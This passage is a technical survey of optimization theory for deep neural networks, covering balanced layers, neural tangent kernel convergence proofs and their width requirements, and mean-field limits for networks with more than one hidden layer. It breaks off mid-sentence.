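Starting each layer near the identity matrix also works. In a regression experiment in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018), a four-layer linear network with weights starting near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer one was still stuck after 100,000. Both improved immediately when their layers started near the identity. A linear layer that starts near the identity is equivalent to a residual block whose own weights start near zero.

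Training time depends on the starting size of the product of all the layers. Suppose the product starts at 0.0001 at every depth, the target is 1, and the learning rate is 1/ℓ for ℓ layers, since deeper chains need smaller steps. The growth term then takes about 9 steps for two layers, 62 for three, 2,000 for ten and 8,500 for a hundred, and never more than 10,000 at any depth. In the hundred-layer chain, each weight starts at 0.91. Saxe and colleagues derived this levelling off with depth and observed it on MNIST.

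Training that starts near the identity can fail if the target has the wrong sign. In a chain whose weights all start at 1 and whose target is −1, gradient flow lowers the weights towards zero and stalls there. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long proved in 2018 that gradient descent from the identity learns efficiently when the target is a positive definite matrix, the matrix counterpart of a positive number.

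### A conserved difference between layers

In the chain, each squared weight wᵢ² changes at the rate 2wᵢ(dwᵢ/dt) = 2u(s − u), where u is the product of all the weights. This rate is the same for every layer, so the difference between any two squared weights never changes.

Du and colleagues prove the same law for ReLU and linear networks of any depth with any differentiable loss. Write ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared weights in a layer. Under gradient flow,

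d‖W‖²/dt = 2 Σ w (dw/dt) = −2 Σ w (∂L/∂w)

The last sum is the total of weight times gradient, which is the same for every layer. The layers' squared norms therefore all change at the same rate, and the differences between them stay constant. For each hidden neuron, the squared norm of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights is also constant. If two adjacent layers have no activation function between them, the whole matrix WᵢWᵢᵀ − Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ is constant.

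The squared norms of the outer layer and a middle layer thus grow by the same amount, even if the middle layer has a thousand times as many weights. If all the weights start near zero, the layers end with nearly equal norms.

The law helps prove convergence. Doubling the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and halving those in another leaves the function unchanged, so a low loss does not by itself prevent one layer from growing without limit while another shrinks. Du and colleagues use the conserved quantity to rule this out for two-layer linear networks that factorize a matrix. They prove that gradient descent from small random weights, with steps that shrink over time, comes as close as desired to a global minimum.

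They also trained a three-layer ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs for 10,000 steps. When the layers started with equal norms, the differences in squared norm between adjacent layers stayed below 0.14. The paper gives the final values as 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68, which contradict that bound, but 42.90 is probably a misprint for 43.90, which would fit it exactly. In a second run, every weight had the same initial variance, so the squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. They ended at 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The gap between the first two layers was still close to its initial value of 9, but their ratio had fallen from 10 to about 1.2.

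The law is exact only for gradient flow with the same learning rate for all layers and no weight decay. In the two-weight chain, a step of size η multiplies the difference of the squares by 1 − η²(s − u)², so finite steps slowly bring the squared weights closer together. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the differences at a rate of 2λ. If two layers have learning rates η₁ and η₂, the conserved quantity becomes ‖W₁‖²/η₁ − ‖W₂‖²/η₂, and the layer with the higher rate gains more squared norm.

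### Unequal starting weights

The conserved difference determines how a two-layer chain learns. Let δ = w₂² − w₁², where w₂ is the outer weight. The product u changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u), and a little algebra turns this into

du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²) (s − u)

The square root is the chain's neural tangent kernel. If δ = 0, the kernel is 2u, which starts near zero and causes the plateau. If |δ| is much larger than 2s, the kernel is nearly constant, and the error decays exponentially from the first step.

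Suppose the target is 1, the outer weight starts at 3 and the inner weight starts at 0. Training ends with the outer weight at 3.02 and the inner weight at 0.33, and the kernel rises from 9 to 9.2. If both weights start at 0.01, they both grow to 1 and the kernel rises from 0.0002 to 2. Training is much faster from the unequal start, but the chain is then in the kernel regime, because the kernel barely changes.

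In 2024, Kunin and colleagues studied layers with unequal starting weights and learning rates, in linear networks and in two-layer networks with piecewise linear activations. In the linear networks, fast feature learning required balanced layers that learned at similar speeds. In the nonlinear ones, an imbalance that made the earlier layer learn faster could accelerate feature learning. A large outer weight makes the inner layer learn faster because it multiplies that layer's gradient. Swapping the two starting weights in the linear chain doesn't change the output, but in a two-layer ReLU network it matters which layer moves, because only the inner layer determines which inputs activate a neuron.

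Even in linear networks, the end-to-end function usually doesn't determine how training will change it. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (3, ⅓) both compute f(x) = x, but their kernels are 2 and about 9.1, so they would respond to a new training example at different speeds. For a single chain, knowing the starting weights solves this problem because they determine the constant δ. *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) examines two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output. In these networks, the end-to-end matrix determines how fast it changes only if training begins at special starting points, including balanced ones. With probability one, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are not among them.

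Tao's criterion requires exact agreement for every smooth loss, so it doesn't rule out a good approximation, which small random weights provide.

### When depth speeds up training

From a balanced start, Arora and colleagues derive a closed equation for a linear network of any depth. With one output, the network computes w · x for some vector w, the product of all its layers. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and g∥ is the part of g that points along w, then

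dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/ℓ) (g + (ℓ − 1) g∥)

With one layer, this is ordinary gradient flow. With three layers, the speed is multiplied by ‖w‖^(4/3), and the part of the gradient along w is tripled. Since w starts near zero, it is roughly equal to the total movement so far. Training therefore speeds up as w moves away from its start, and movement in the direction already taken is amplified, much as it is with momentum, an optimization technique. The width of the hidden layers does not appear in the equation, and in the experiments, hidden layers with one neuron trained about as fast as layers with a hundred.

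Whether extra layers speed up training depends on the loss. Arora and colleagues used a regression task with 2,565 examples and 128 features, and tuned the learning rate for each depth. With squared loss, two- and three-layer networks trained slightly more slowly than a single layer, in line with Saxe and colleagues' results. With the fourth power of the residual as the loss, they trained much faster than the single layer.

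*Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) attributes slow training on such losses to the step size, which must be small at first, when the loss is steep, and is then too small once the loss flattens. Suppose a single-layer model has to fit targets of 10 and 1 on two examples, using a separate weight for each that starts near zero. The learning rate must be below about 0.02 to keep the first weight from diverging, so the second weight closes at most 2% of its gap on the first step and a smaller share later. In a three-layer network, ‖w‖ is close to 10 once the first example fits, which multiplies the learning speed for the second by about 22. This multiplier is small at the beginning, when the residuals are largest.

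On the fourth-power loss, a three-layer network with plain gradient descent also trained faster than a single layer with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, two optimizers that adapt their learning rates. A single layer with Adam was faster still, and adding layers sped it up further. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, replacing each fully connected matrix with a product of two added about 15% more parameters and considerably sped up training. These are small experiments, and *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* predicts that the effect in nonlinear networks will vary with the setting.

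### Equal and unequal learning rates

Using different learning rates for different layers can also change the balance. In *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, Pang and colleagues calculate the test loss of linear networks after each of the first two steps of gradient descent. They fix the sum of two layers' learning rates and ask how best to divide it.

For the two-layer network, the formulas give the following losses at a width of h = 1,000 and a total rate of 2h√h. The loss before training is about 1.

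| | Whole rate on one layer | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.879 | 0.880 |
| After two steps | 0.764 | 0.590 |

After one step, splitting the learning rate equally between the two layers is the worst division, but only by about 1/h. The approximation behind the formula has an error of the same order, so the two-layer theorem is weak evidence for unequal rates. Pang and colleagues attribute the advantage of unequal rates to the layers' different roles, with the first forming features and the second reading them out. However, their formula is symmetric in the two rates, so it doesn't show which layer should have the higher rate.

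The advantage of equal rates is much larger after two steps. The first step adds a component aligned with the target to each layer that it trains. In the second step, each layer's gradient passes through the other layer's new component, and this contribution depends on the product of the two rates. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when the rates are equal. Pang and colleagues prove that the equal split is a local minimum of the two-step loss if the network is wide enough and each rate is between about h and h√h.

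Their three-layer network behaves similarly, although they freeze its output weights, so they again train only two layers. The one-step effect can be substantial here. At a total rate of h = 1,000, one step on a single layer lowers the loss to 0.001, but splitting the rate equally between the two layers leaves it at 0.064. The proof that equal rates become locally optimal after two steps covers rates up to about h^(2/3).

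The largest allowed learning rate drops from h√h in the two-layer network to h in the three-layer network because the two networks scale their outputs differently. The limit is the rate at which one step changes a weight matrix by about as much as its own size. The two-layer network has h outputs and multiplies them by 1/h, while the three-layer network has one output and multiplies it by 1/√h. Apart from these multipliers, the leading terms of the gradients have the same norm in both networks, so the multipliers account for the whole factor of √h. The comparison therefore does not show that a third layer requires smaller steps.

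In simulations, equal learning rates were also locally optimal over as many as 512 steps. The same shift from unequal to equal rates appeared in linear networks with four and eight layers and, less symmetrically, in a ReLU network with two trained layers and a frozen output. The results compare rates that stay fixed throughout each run, so they do not directly show that a schedule should start with unequal rates and equalize them later. Pang and colleagues tested one such schedule, which gives the layer with the smaller norm the higher rate. In a two-layer network whose layers started with norms of 1 and 6, it reached a lower test loss than a uniform rate.

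### Training the outer layer faster

A nonlinear network is easier to analyse when its layers learn at very different speeds. *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) studies an infinitely wide two-layer network whose outer layer learns 1/ε times as fast as its inner layer, where ε is small. As ε goes to zero, the network's training approaches layerwise training, which many proofs about deeper networks use.

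The target, y = φ(u* · x), depends on the input x only through its component along an unknown unit vector u*, and the function φ is also unknown. The inputs are Gaussian, and each hidden neuron's incoming weights form a unit vector that can only rotate. Gerbelot and Mourrat expand φ into a constant part, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. They prove that the network learns the constant part within a time of order ε ln(1/ε) and the linear part within a time of order √ε ln(1/ε). It begins to learn the quadratic part on a time scale of about ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001 and the constants set to 1, these times are roughly 0.001, 0.02 and 0.1.

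The constant part needs only the outer layer, which is fast. The linear part needs both layers. Let a be a neuron's outer weight and q the overlap between its incoming weights and u*, which starts near zero. Leaving out constants, the early equations are

dq/dt = a and da/dt = q/ε

These are the equations of the two-weight chain, except that one weight learns 1/ε times faster. Both a and q grow exponentially at the rate 1/√ε, which explains the factor √ε in the learning time. The conserved quantity is now εa² − q², so q ends up about √ε times as large as a. When the network has learned the linear part, the typical outer weight is of order ε^(−1/4) and the typical overlap is of order ε^(1/4), or 10 and 0.1 in the example. The network therefore fits the linear part with large outer weights, while its neurons have barely turned towards the hidden direction.

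Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had predicted these stages with non-rigorous methods. When analyzing the quadratic and later parts, they ignored the parts the network had already learned. Gerbelot and Mourrat show that this simplification fails, because the earlier parts continue to constrain the weights. When the network starts learning the quadratic part, a small fraction of the neurons grow strongly, and the rest adjust in a way that preserves the constant and linear parts.

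## The kernel regime, where one-hidden-layer proofs extend to deep networks

Depth complicates training least when a network is so wide that its weights barely change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel K in 2018 and studied it under NTK scaling, with the depth fixed and the width going to infinity. They proved that, in this limit, K does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. A network of any fixed depth therefore trains like a linear model.

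A small example has an exact solution. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼx, with m neurons, input 1 and target 1. Half of the wⱼ start at −1 and all the other weights start at 1, so the initial output is 0. Fitting the target by gradient flow moves each weight by about 5% at a width of 100 and by 0.5% at a width of 10,000. The kernel rises from 2 to 2.01 at width 100 and to 2.0001 at width 10,000. The full weight vector travels about 0.7 at both widths, but its initial length is 14 at width 100 and 141 at width 10,000.

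### Why the loss reaches zero

Let r be the vector of the n residuals, and let K now stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training examples. Under gradient flow on the squared loss,

dr/dt = −(1/n) K r

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of residuals that K only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If K is constant, the part of r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ decays as e^(−λₖt/n). The whole residual therefore vanishes if the smallest eigenvalue is positive. For two examples, if K has 1 on the diagonal and c off it, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. The difference between the two residuals decays at a rate proportional to 1 − c, which is small for similar inputs and zero for identical ones.

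In a network of finite width K moves, and a convergence proof has to show that it cannot move far. The usual argument has four steps:

1. At the random start, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least some λ > 0 with high probability.
2. While the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2, the length of r is at most e^(−λt/2n) times its initial value.
3. The gradients shrink with the residuals, so the weights travel a total distance of at most √(2/λ) times the initial length of r.
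4. In a wide enough network, moving the weights that far lowers the smallest eigenvalue by less than λ/2.

A proof by contradiction avoids circularity, even though the decay assumes a stable kernel and the kernel's stability assumes decay. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue falls to λ/2 for the first time at some moment. The residuals decay until then, so the weights are still close enough to their initial values that the eigenvalue is above λ/2, which is a contradiction. For gradient descent with finite steps, induction over the steps replaces this argument.

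Depth affects the initial size of λ and how quickly K changes as the weights move, but it plays no part in the decay or the length of the path. The proof requires only that K's smallest eigenvalue stay away from zero, so K itself can change. Lee (2021), in *Beyond Linearization in Deep Learning*, points to a two-layer convergence theorem that holds at widths where K may be far from its infinite-width limit.

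The guaranteed rate is pessimistic because it assumes that every residual lies along the eigenvector where error shrinks most slowly. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) compares the standard bound with real training curves and looks for a tighter bound that matches them.

### The theorem for deep networks

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) gives such a proof for deep ReLU networks of finite width. The proof assumes that every input has length 1 and that any two inputs are at least δ apart. The weights start from suitably scaled normal distributions, and the width of every hidden layer is at least a certain polynomial in the number of examples n, the depth ℓ and 1/δ. With probability close to 1, gradient descent then brings the squared loss below any chosen ε > 0. The number of steps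 is at most a polynomial in n and ℓ, divided by δ² and multiplied by log(1/ε), so each further tenfold reduction in ε adds the same number of steps to the bound. Versions of the theorem cover stochastic gradient descent, other losses, and convolutional and residual networks.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove their main theorem for networks in which only the middle layers are trained and the first and outer layers keep their random starting values. They chose this setup because, under some scalings, training all the layers together behaves as if only the outer layer were learning. Training only the outer layer is a convex problem, and solving it would reveal little about how deep networks train. They say the result extends to training all the layers.

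The hard part was proving that the dependence on depth is polynomial. A random ReLU layer can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2, so multiplying the worst cases over 20 layers gives a factor of about a million. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the product of all the layers stretches a vector by a factor of at most order √ℓ. They also prove that if the change to each weight matrix stretches any vector by a factor of at most ω, the share of neurons that switch on or off in a layer is at most of order ω^(2/3)ℓ. The relative change in K is then at most of order ω^(1/3)ℓ³, up to logarithms. Training only needs an ω proportional to 1/√m, so the share of neurons that switch and the relative change in K both approach zero as the width m grows.

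*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a concurrent paper on smooth activations, requires a width of n⁴ times an exponential in the depth for plain networks, but only n⁴ℓ² for residual ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that this does not show an exponential advantage for residual connections, since with ReLU both kinds of network need only polynomial width. They add that the other paper's bounds also depend on the smallest eigenvalue of a recursively defined kernel, and that it is unclear how this eigenvalue changes with depth.

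### How much width the proofs need

The polynomial in the 2018 theorem is very large. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) gives it as n²⁴ℓ¹²/δ⁸ and reduces it to n⁸ℓ¹²/δ⁴ by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient and a shorter path for the weights. The reduced polynomial still grows with the twelfth power of the depth.

Later proofs needed less width because they used only one layer's term in the kernel K. Adding the other layers' terms cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so a lower bound on one term's smallest eigenvalue is enough. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) uses the outer layer's term, which contains the overlaps of the last hidden features but no activation slopes, so the proof does not have to count neurons that switch. Only the last hidden layer has to be wide, with a width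 of about n³ if the input and the other layers are far narrower than n.

If the width m is less than n, the outer layer's term must have some zero eigenvalues, because it is an n × n matrix built from only m features. The last middle layer has m² weights, so all n eigenvalues of its term can be nonzero once m² reaches n. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) uses this term to show that about √n neurons per layer can be enough to make every eigenvalue of the kernel positive. That is essentially the minimum width, since fitting n arbitrary targets takes about n weights.

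| Result | Width as a power of n | At n = 1,000 | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | n²⁴ | 10⁷² | ReLU, every hidden layer wide |
| Zou and Gu | n⁸ | 10²⁴ | ReLU, every hidden layer wide |
| Nguyen | n³ | 10⁹ | ReLU, one wide layer |
| Bombari and colleagues | √n | 32 | Smooth activations, special start |

The last row is less practical than it looks. The formal condition includes logarithms, which would raise 32 to about 72,000. The convergence proof also starts from unusual weights. The neurons of the last hidden layer come in pairs with opposite outer weights, so the output is exactly zero, and the variance of the outer weights is multiplied by d³n², where d is the input dimension. With larger outer weights, the inner layers need to move less, as in the two-weight chain. In an experiment without the enlarged weights, four-layer ReLU networks trained with Adam still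 reached zero loss once their widths were of order √n.

In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) put the requirements of existing proofs for gradient descent under the standard parameterization at n^(5/3) for two-layer networks and n² for deeper ones.

A network needs more width to stay close to its kernel model than to reach zero loss. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the squared gap between a deep ReLU network of depth ℓ and width m and its kernel model by a multiple of ℓ^(14/3)(ηT)^(7/3)/m^(1/3) after T steps with learning rate η. Keeping this bound fixed while doubling the depth takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times the width. This is an upper bound, so the real gap may grow much more slowly.

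### Deep and shallow kernels

The hidden features hardly change in this regime, so depth can help only by providing a better fixed kernel. But Bietti and Bach (2020) prove in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that deep fully connected ReLU networks have essentially the same kernel as shallow ones.

For inputs of length 1, the infinite-width kernel depends only on the angle θ between two inputs. Of the first-layer neurons active on one input, a fraction 1 − θ/π are also active on the other. When θ is small, a random ReLU layer leaves the angle almost unchanged, so nearly the same fraction applies in every hidden layer. Each layer's term in K loses one factor of 1 − θ/π for every hidden layer between its weights and the output. With each term scaled to 1 at θ = 0, the sum for ℓ layers is approximately

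K ≈ ℓ − (ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2) θ/π

The kernel has a sharp peak at θ = 0, and depth makes the peak steeper without changing its shape.

Bietti and Bach show that the shape of the kernel near θ = 0 and θ = π, where the inputs are opposite, determines how fast its eigenvalues fall with frequency. On a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine waves. For ReLU networks of every depth, the eigenvalue at a high frequency k is proportional to k^(−d), where d is the input dimension. In three dimensions, doubling the frequency therefore makes a pattern eight times slower to learn. The two-layer kernel without biases lacks either the even or the odd high frequencies, but adding a bias restores them. Apart from these missing frequencies, deep and shallow kernels can represent the same set of functions with finite norm, the usual measure of what a kernel method can learn.

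Kernel regression on 50,000 images gave the following test accuracies, in percent. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Layers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.49 | 90.65 |
| 3 | 98.53 | 90.62 |
| 4 | 98.49 | 90.55 |
| 5 | 98.46 | 90.50 |

The theorem concerns high frequencies, and the constant in front of k^(−d) changes with depth, so kernels of different depths can still differ. The theorem also leaves open whether depth helps in convolutional networks. With step activations, which output 0 or 1, deeper networks have richer kernels, but a step has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the inner layers.

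The kernel regime therefore explains how gradient descent can bring a deep ReLU network to zero training loss, but not why a deep network would be preferable to a shallow one. Some target functions also take far more examples to learn in this regime than when the features can adapt.

### Depth relative to width

The frozen-kernel theorem assumes a fixed depth as the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both grow in fully connected ReLU networks. With Gaussian starting weights, each layer of width m multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance of about 5/m. The product of these factors over ℓ layers has a mean square of about (1 + 5/m)^ℓ, or roughly exp(5ℓ/m). Hanin and Nica prove that the mean square of K(x, x), divided by its squared mean, grows in the same way up to constant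 factors. The exponential is 1.05 for ten layers of width 1,000 and 148 for a hundred layers of width 100.

The kernel also moves more in deeper networks. After one step on a single example x, the average relative change in K(x, x), per unit of learning rate, is of order

(ℓ²/(md)) exp(5ℓ/m)

Doubling the depth at a fixed width raises this estimate at least fourfold. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, the change stays comparable to K even in an infinitely large network. Hanin and Nica suggest that such networks can learn features from the data, although their theorem covers only the start of training and one example at a time. They also note that training becomes unstable unless ℓ/m is fairly small, and conjecture that a small but nonzero ratio allows both stable training and weak feature learning.

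Following K through the rest of training is harder. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, writes the rate of change of K in terms of a third-order kernel, whose rate of change involves a fourth-order one, and so on without end. Theorists simplify such problems by keeping only the leading terms in 1/m. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, computed the first-order corrections to the kernel's statistics and found that they matched randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU, they proved that the corrections vanish when the two inputs are the same. This agrees with Hanin and Nica, whose formula for the mean of K(x, x) does not contain the width.

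### How far practical networks are from the regime

Practical networks often train far from the kernel limit, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). The limit's assumptions include infinite width, an infinitesimal learning rate, and weights that stay near their starting values (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, 2025).

A network's distance from the kernel regime changes during training. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the kernels of finite networks as changing significantly, and builds on measurements by Fort and colleagues (2020), who found that the kernel changed quickly during the first few passes through the data and much more slowly afterwards, when training became approximately linear. A kernel model may therefore describe late training well, but with a kernel that the network learned from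 the data.

The loss function can also take a wide network out of the kernel regime. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) trained a fully connected network of width 2,000 on six points with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The kernel was stable across widths at the start, but both it and the outputs diverged during training. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity, so the weights cannot stay near their starting values indefinitely, however wide the network is. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because it only has to show that training reaches 100% accuracy on the training data, which requires the loss to be low but not to approach zero.

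Tsipory and colleagues prove convergence without keeping the weights close to their initial values. They add constant random noise and matching weight decay to gradient flow, and show that events that are extremely unlikely under the starting distribution, such as K having a nearly zero eigenvalue, remain unlikely throughout training. The proof covers deep networks with smooth activations, but it requires widths of about n² for two layers and n³ for more, and the noise keeps the expected loss above a positive constant. In their two-layer experiment, the gradients of the outputs turned substantially away from their initial directions under noisy training. This shows a departure from the kernel regime but not necessarily useful feature learning, since noise alone can turn the gradients.

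*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) allows the weights to move far without added noise. One block near the output must be wider than about n times d, but the other layers can be narrow, and the learning rate need not shrink as the width grows. However, the theorem guarantees only that training comes close to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be a global minimum.

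## Mean-field theory, where a second hidden layer changes the problem

Under mean-field scaling, the weights have to move substantially to change the output, so the network is outside the kernel regime and a convergence proof cannot treat it as a linear model. For two-layer networks, theorists found a substitute for linearity in 2018, but it relies on the network having only one hidden layer.

### Neurons as particles

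Under mean-field scaling, a two-layer network is

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

Exchanging two neurons, along with all their weights, leaves the sum unchanged. The output therefore depends only on how the pairs (a, w) are distributed. If ρ is that distribution, the output is an average over it:

f(x) = E_ρ[a σ(w · x)]

Physicists treat a gas in much the same way, working with the density of its particles instead of a list of their positions.

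The output is linear in ρ but not in the weights. Mixing two distributions in equal parts gives the average of their outputs, so a convex loss, such as the squared loss, is convex in ρ. In the chain f(x) = awx from the introduction, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit, but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not. A network with half its neurons at each of the two original points also fits.

Training also has a simple description in terms of ρ. A neuron's gradient depends on its own weights and on the residuals, which depend only on ρ. With a learning rate proportional to m, gradient flow moves each neuron according to

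d(a, w)/dt = −E[r(x) ∇(a σ(w · x))]

where the expectation is over the data and the gradient is with respect to a and w. As m grows, the random fluctuations in ρ average out. Neurons that start as independent draws then remain nearly independent, each moving through a field that the whole population creates. Probabilists call the limit a McKean–Vlasov process.

### Why convexity is not enough

Gradient descent moves neurons continuously. It cannot remove them from one place and create them in another, so it cannot mix distributions freely. Convexity in ρ therefore does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. For example, if every neuron in a ReLU network starts with a = 0 and w = 0, the neurons never move.

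Chizat and Bach (2018) avoid such traps by starting from a distribution that covers every direction of w. Suppose training converges to a distribution that is not optimal. By convexity, the residuals must then correlate with some possible neuron, so E[r(x) σ(w · x)] is nonzero for some w. A topological argument shows that the population contains a neuron with those incoming weights, because a continuous motion of the population cannot empty a region of directions that it covered at the start. That neuron's outer weight would keep growing at a roughly constant rate, which contradicts convergence.

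Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) instead add noise and weight decay to gradient descent. The noise spreads the neurons out, and in the limit training minimizes the loss plus a penalty on concentrated distributions. This objective is convex in ρ and has a single minimum. The network ends near the global optimum but not at it, because the noise never stops.

Without noise, the theorem assumes that training converges and proves only that the endpoint is optimal. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, call verifying that assumption an open problem even for one hidden layer. Neither approach gives the training time for a general network.

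### Weights that belong to pairs of neurons

With a second hidden layer, the network becomes

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(z₂ⱼ), with z₂ⱼ = (1/m) Σₖ W₂ⱼₖ σ(wₖ · x)

The middle weight W₂ⱼₖ connects neuron k in the first hidden layer to neuron j in the second. A distribution of the values in W₂ does not show which neurons each weight connects.

Even with two neurons per layer, middle weight matrices with the same entries can give different outputs. Let the first layer's features be positive numbers u and v, let the outer weights be 1 and −1, and use ReLU. If the middle weights are (1, 1) into the first neuron and (0, 0) into the second, the output is (u + v)/4. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix still contains two ones and two zeros, but the output is (u − v)/4.

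The symmetries are also harder to handle, because two of them act on the same matrix, W₂. Reordering the neurons in the first hidden layer permutes its columns, and reordering those in the second permutes its rows. A two-layer network has only one such symmetry, which is removed by replacing the list of neurons with a distribution. Pham and Nguyen credit this account of the difficulty to Andrea Montanari.

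To solve this problem, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos tried nesting distributions inside one another, but they found no finite number of levels that gives closed equations. The first level describes each first-layer neuron by the distribution of its outgoing weights, along with the second-layer neurons they reach. Updating those second-layer neurons requires the distributions of their incoming weights, along with the first-layer neurons they come from, and so on.

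Convexity fails as well. Mixing two populations of first-layer neurons averages the sum z₂ⱼ before it passes through the activation function. If one population gives a sum of 2 and the other −2, their ReLU outputs are 2 and 0, which average to 1, but an equal mixture has a sum of 0 and outputs σ(0) = 0.

Giving every second-layer neuron its own copy of the first layer recovers much of the linearity. The result is a tree, with m² first-layer neurons instead of m. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach Spaces Associated with Multi-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that finite trees and finite networks compute exactly the same functions, and use trees to study approximation. They warn that sharing neurons makes a large difference to gradient training. A shared neuron follows the sum of the signals from all the second-layer neurons, whereas each copy in a tree would follow the signal from only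 one.

### Dependence along a path

Even infinite width does not make the weights of a deeper network independent. In a three-layer network, one example's contribution to the update of W₂ⱼₖ is proportional to

r aⱼ σ′(z₂ⱼ) σ(wₖ · x)

This contains one outer weight, aⱼ, and one first-layer neuron, wₖ, rather than averages over many. Training therefore makes W₂ⱼₖ depend on both, and the dependence does not fade as the network widens.

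*A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks* describes how weights depend on one another in networks with at least three hidden layers. A weight next to the first or outer layer depends on the weight it connects to in that layer. Weights further inside are connected to the rest of the network only through averages over many neurons. These averages become deterministic at infinite width, so the inner weights decouple. The paper therefore analyses whole paths of weights from the input to the output, which become independent in the limit if they share no neurons.

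In a network with three hidden layers and independent starting weights, the same averaging makes every neuron in the second hidden layer compute the same function in the infinite-width limit. Each neuron averages over infinitely many weights drawn from the same distribution, so the averages are equal. A network with two hidden layers avoids this problem because its second hidden layer feeds the outer weights directly, and neurons with different outer weights receive different updates.

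### Limits that keep track of the pairs

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos avoid the problem by sending the widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the first hidden layer while the second keeps a fixed number of neurons, N₂. A first-layer neuron and its N₂ outgoing weights then form a particle with a fixed number of coordinates, so the two-layer theory applies. Before letting N₂ grow, they rewrite each weight as a function of its starting value and those of its neighbours, so they no longer need a distribution over ever longer lists of coordinates.

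All the layers train in this limit if the learning rates grow with the widths in the right way. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos tested the rates on CIFAR-10, using a network with eight convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and mean-field multipliers. The network reached a high test accuracy with scaled rates, but its accuracy stayed very low when every layer used the same unscaled rate. The drawback of the theory is that it takes the first hidden layer's width to infinity before the second's, so it describes a network whose first hidden layer is far wider than its second. The error bound, of order 1/√N₂, covers only the second limit.

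*A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks* sends all the widths to infinity together, but freezes the first and outer layers. The paper offers no method for handling the separate time scales of these layers and the middle ones, but suggests that rescaling the learning rates would also work. For width N and step size ε, the expected gap between the real loss and its limit is at most a constant times

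√(D/N) + ε + √(εD)

where D is the largest dimension of any layer's input or output units. The constant depends on the training time and the depth. The proof has to deal with an unusual difficulty, because the limiting equations contain the distribution of one layer's weights given those of the next. Such conditional distributions can jump when the joint distribution changes only slightly. The proof confines the solutions to a set on which no jump can occur.

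E and Wojtowytsch keep the identity of each neuron by labelling it with a number between 0 and 1. The middle weights become a function on a square, and the network becomes a nested integral:

f(x) = ∫ a(s) σ( ∫ W₂(s, t) σ(w(t) · x) dt ) ds

A finite network corresponds to functions that are constant on small intervals and squares. Gradient flow changes these functions but not the labels. E and Wojtowytsch prove that the path norm, which sums the absolute products of the weights along all paths from input to output, grows at most polynomially with training time. This description does not suit independent random weights well, because the function on the square becomes more and more jagged as the width increases and does not converge to an ordinary function.

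Pham and Nguyen also use labels, but draw them from abstract probability spaces built to suit the starting weights, a construction they call a neuronal embedding. Neuron k of the first hidden layer gets a random label Cₖ, and neuron j of the second gets a label C′ⱼ. Three fixed functions turn the labels into starting weights w(Cₖ), W₂(Cₖ, C′ⱼ) and a(C′ⱼ). These weights must have the same joint distribution as the finite network's starting weights. Pham and Nguyen prove that suitable labels exist whenever the starting weights in each layer are independent draws from one distribution.

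A single infinite network then serves for every width, since drawing m labels per layer produces a finite one. Both networks train from the same start, all layers included, and the theorem bounds how far they drift apart. If both hidden layers have width m, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ every weight of the finite network stays within

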